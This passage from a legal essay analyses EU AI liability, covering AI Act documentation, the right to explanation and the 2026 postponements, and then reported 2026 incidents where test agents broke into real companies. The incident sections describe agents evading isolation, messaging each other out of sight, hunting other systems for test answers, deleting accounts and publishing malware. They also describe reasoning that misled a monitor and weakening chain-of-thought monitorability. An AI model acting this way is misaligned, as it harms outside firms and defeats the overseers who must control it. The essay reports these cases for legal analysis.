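| Instructions for use (article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known limits, how to read the output and logs | No separate period | The company that uses the system |
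| Explanation (article 86) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not applicable | The person affected |

The technical documents include the test results that the accountant and the family in the pram case need, but claimants can see them only with a court's disclosure order. The ten-year retention period for these documents matches the normal time limit for product liability claims. The six-month period for logs is much too short, because someone rejected in January who sees a lawyer in September may find that the log no longer exists.

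A rejected person may also get help from an equality body. Under the amended article 77, public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a company's AI Act documents through the authority that supervises the market. An equality body supporting the accountant's case could learn from those documents what to ask for in court.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the current text of the Act's right to an explanation. The right applies when a company or authority bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. It therefore covers a recruiter who rejects an applicant based on the system's score, a case the GDPR may not cover. But it requires less detail than the GDPR, and the employer must give the explanation even though it may know little about software it bought. The right also applies only where no other EU law already provides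 it. For this reason, a commentary published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption questioned how much the right adds to the GDPR, but still expected it to be useful.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's standard also applies to article 86, since both laws call for "meaningful" information. It says an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a possible breach, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to an authority. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

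The shared wording helps BEUC's argument, but the CJEU relied heavily on the GDPR's right to contest a decision, whereas the AI Act only lets people complain to an authority. A court could therefore accept a shorter explanation under article 86, for instance that the software ranked the accountant 74th of 120 and that the recruiter followed the ranking. She would then know that the software influenced the decision, but not whether her age affected her rank.

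### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The law does not yet require most of this evidence. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to delay them, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an updated timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

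The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the new dates.

| System | Start of the duties |
| --- | --- |
| Credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, including most robots | Separate machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |

The street-cleaning robot falls under the last row. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those on logs and documents, into the EU's machinery law.

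The amendments did not postpone article 86 itself, but it has no practical effect yet. No system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states. The presentation described the original proposal, but the final text postpones the same rules.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A scoring system released in November 2027 could still be in use in 2032 without the logs that newer systems must keep. Read literally, the exemption also covers the banks and employers that use such a system, so they might not owe anyone an explanation under article 86. Suppliers and users of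 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

A claimant in December 2026 therefore cannot argue that a company broke the AI Act by keeping no log or test report. She can still ask for any records the company has, and many suppliers are already preparing documents for 2027. The GDPR has no exemption for old systems, so the cheapest first step for someone refused a loan or job is to request an explanation.

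## AI agents that broke into companies in 2026: who answers, and what their reasoning shows

Someone who is refused a phone contract can ask for the reasons, but a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has no such right, even though the agent usually leaves a far longer record than a credit score does. An AI agent is a system that works through a long task by itself, running programs and choosing each step based on the last result. Many agents write out their reasoning as they go, and the developer can store this text with a log of the agent's actions. The whole record is called a transcript.

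In 2026, several AI agents broke into real companies while their developers were testing them. Most of what we know about these incidents comes from the developers' accounts, not from courts.

### What the developers reported

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages in a shared software store, and searched other companies' systems for test answers. They obtained some private data and login details for internal systems. Most already had the right answer to their task but wrongly thought the marking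 was stricter than it was, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In September, it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

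| Model | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
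| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company | It stopped after recognising a real company's name |

### Why product liability hardly helps

Only private individuals can claim compensation under either Product Liability Directive, so Hugging Face could not use them to recover its own costs. A developer also has a defence if it never released the product. Under the new directive, a first commercial use in the EU can count instead of a sale, and a claimant could argue that testing a future product is commercial use. But that argument fails if the tests ran on servers in America.

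Private users may be able to claim under the new directive if a released agent deletes their photographs from a website. If the agent only reads their messages, they would have to claim under data-protection law, perhaps against the website. The CJEU held in 2023 that a hacked company must prove that its security was appropriate. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, so a hacked company could be sued before it brings a claim of its own.

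The company's own claim depends on national fault law, normally that of the country where the damage occurred. Suppose an agent under test enters the systems of a software firm in Hamburg. The firm spends €60,000 restoring customer records that the agent deleted, and €40,000 finding out what else it copied. (The case is invented.)

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code covers damage to property but not purely financial loss. German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held them, so the firm can probably recover the €60,000, though this is less clear if it rents storage from a cloud provider. The €40,000 is harder to recover. If a human hacker had copied the data, the firm could use section 823(2), which makes people liable for breaking a law that protects others, such as the criminal ban on spying out data. But that crime requires intent, and nobody at the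 developer intended a break-in, so the firm may recover less than if the intruder had been human. In France, article 1240 of the Civil Code also covers financial loss, so a firm that proved carelessness could claim the full €100,000.

### Developer, testing contractor or customer

Anthropic, the developer, had hired an outside firm, Irregular, to build the test environments. It attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms. It says either firm could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live, and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

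On these facts a court could find both firms careless. Under German law each would then owe the Hamburg firm the full amount, so the victim would not have to find out which of them had misunderstood the other. The contract and the messages between the two firms would matter later, when they divided the cost. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This statement describes how Anthropic reviews its own mistakes, and the company's lawyers would surely deny that it is an admission of liability.

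Responsibility is divided differently when the tester deliberately gives the model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design and was running without its usual cyber safeguards. A claimant would look first at how closely AISI supervised the test. To hold Anthropic liable as well, she would need to show something more, for instance that it knew of a danger and failed to tell AISI.

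In ordinary use, the customer who gives the agent its task could be liable too. If a shop orders a security check of its own website but enters a competitor's address, a judge would easily see that it was careless. The customer is more likely to be held liable if it has switched off the developer's protections. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

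The victim may also bear part of the loss. If the Hamburg firm protected its customer records with a weak password, a German court could reduce its compensation. This argument would be weaker against Hugging Face, because the agents used previously unknown flaws in its systems.

### What people at OpenAI knew

OpenAI ran its tests itself, so no contractor shares the blame. Its own timeline contains strong evidence of carelessness, most of it about people's conduct.

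In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the software store. The security team closed one known hole, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May and entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, more than six weeks later. A company can hardly defend itself by saying that one team failed to warn another, since organising such warnings is part of taking care.

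OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. The company writes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This nearly satisfies the "but for" test. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, partly with hindsight, so its lawyers could argue that the older version might have missed the signs. A claimant's expert should test this by running the early July version on the stored transcripts.

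The company could defend leaving out the safeguards by arguing that the tests were meant to measure what its models could do without them. That purpose is legitimate, but it makes isolating the test more important. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A court can expect a developer that removes that much protection to check the remaining barriers very carefully.

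### Replaying an agent's decisions

Anthropic's researchers replayed their transcripts, much as the expert replayed the pram accident. They changed part of the model's input and counted how often it still took the harmful action. These experiments are relevant to several precautions that a claimant might say were missing.

| Missing precaution | Evidence from Anthropic | Does it help to prove causation? |
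| --- | --- | --- |
| No route to the internet | Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened | Yes, very strongly |
| A working way to give up | With one, the research model quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone | Yes |
| A clear limit on permitted targets | A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came last, but in 40% if three turns followed it | Only partly |
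| More training in respecting limits | A comparison version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst | Weakly |

The open connection is the claimant's best argument, and she can prove it without the model's reasoning. She has another simple argument in the case of the early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. A log of those attempts would be enough to show that a working command would very probably have prevented the break-in.

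It is less certain that a limit on targets would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that clear instructions about permitted systems would have kept Claude off the internet. The later reruns cast doubt on this, at least for Mythos 5. If a reminder lost much of its effect after three turns, an instruction given at the start might not have stayed effective through a run of almost 1,900 actions.

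A claimant would certainly quote Anthropic's statement that it was a mistake to leave certain exercises out of the training of Mythos 5. The exercises reward a model for accepting failure instead of evading an obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version with them but released another without them, which employees found more usable. But its tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two versions, within the usual variation, so the decision was not necessarily careless, even though it turned out badly. Nobody can show, either, that the other version would not have broken into outside companies.

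Reruns of an agent are also less reliable than the replay of the pram accident. The robot's software received exactly the same images again, whereas in the longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses. Results also vary from run to run. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If a developer cites one instance of good behaviour as proof of a safe design, the claimant will probably ask for reruns.

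To check such figures, the claimant's expert needs the model, and nobody outside the company can buy an internal research model. OpenAI has at least quarantined the model behind most of its incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and employees. A court could give its own expert similar access.

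### Could the developers have foreseen it?

As in the ginger beer case, it is enough that a careful company would have expected the general danger, which here is that an agent might look for forbidden ways out of a test. Anthropic had already described milder cases in its published model reports, including a model that searched for users' login details. AISI describes another agent that was accidentally given a test it could not solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, but did no damage.

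Foreseeability also changes with time. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026, when the company could still have argued that nobody expected a model to attack strangers because of a faulty test. That argument became much weaker for every developer after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and by 2027 it will hardly persuade a judge.

### A reckless model and a careless company

Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "recklessness", meaning that they kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm. It also found biased reasoning. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from its run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions, and it usually described its findings as part of a simulation.

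In law, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and take it without justification. American courts can award punitive damages for this. A model is not a person and owes nobody a duty of care, so a court cannot simply treat its recklessness as the company's. The claimant has to find a careless decision by people, such as starting the test without checking the connection.

The same distinction applies to what a model writes. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack, because no monitor was reading the agent's reasoning at the time. At most, it supports the argument that someone should have been reading that reasoning. What the internal team saw in late May is much better evidence of what OpenAI knew, because employees' knowledge can count as the company's.

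A model's recklessness could still matter in other kinds of claim. Under product liability, it would be a dangerous property of the product, like weak brakes. The Expert Group also suggested in 2019 that a company using an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. A court would then compare Mythos 5 with a careful human tester. The model looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could open an email account and publish its software. Anthropic thinks a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. Under the suggested rule, the model's conduct could make the company liable even if its staff had been careful. However, Section 831 of the German Civil Code was written for human workers, so judges would have to extend it to cover AI.

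### Reasoning that is untrue or unwritten

In July, Anthropic accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation, largely because the models had written that they were. In September it said that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" from what the models wrote. This is a useful warning for courts, since the company had the full transcripts and still changed its reading within weeks. The Hamburg firm's claim would hold whatever the model believed, because leaving the connection open was careless in either case.

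The researchers had found that Mythos 5's answers depended on who it was told would read them. When asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged this in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of those the question described as private notes. The researchers also used a tool to look for signs of doubt inside the network. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

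Written reasoning can even make a record harder to judge. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, another AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The repeated statements that nothing was real had misled it. A judge who reads hundreds of confident remarks about a simulation could make the same mistake, so an expert witness should begin with what the agent did.

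Future transcripts may contain less reasoning to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

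Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it.

That is a serious problem for anyone trying to stop an agent in time, but it matters less for a later claim if somebody has kept a log of the agent's actions. The victim's own records can help too. Hugging Face, with contributions from OpenAI, published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack (Fortune, 2026). The two companies seem to be on good terms, since Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's help.

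Smaller victims may never learn they have a claim. When Anthropic first contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the January incident. Staff found it only in August, while collecting files for METR. A company may fail to find evidence it holds, as with Tesla's missing file. A duty to keep action logs and notify victims would help the Hamburg firm more than a right to have the model's reasoning explained.

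### The dispute over new liability rules

The incidents revived the argument about the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, says fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating anyone. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Benifei thinks the withdrawal left victims with unsolved problems in proving fault and causation.

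Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

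Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet while European developers fall behind their competitors. Axel Voss, from the same group, instead proposed international inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy, with compulsory testing before release, notification of incidents and liability requirements.

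Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal, saying the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability.

Síkela's account of the politics is plausible, but the AI Act would not compensate the Hamburg firm, and the Product Liability Directive excludes it because it is a company. Reviving the old proposal unchanged would not help much either. Its disclosure orders covered only high-risk systems, and a research model under test would probably not count as one. Its main presumption concerned a link that the firm can already prove from the open connection. Van Sparrentak's idea fits these incidents better. A useful version would make whoever runs such a test strictly liable for losses from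 break-ins, including purely financial ones.

The idea has some support in the industry. Stanciuc mentions a Politico report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

For now, the Commission is relying on the AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by fines, began on 2 August. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Their answers could lead to a fine, but the Act gives the hacked companies no right to see those answers.
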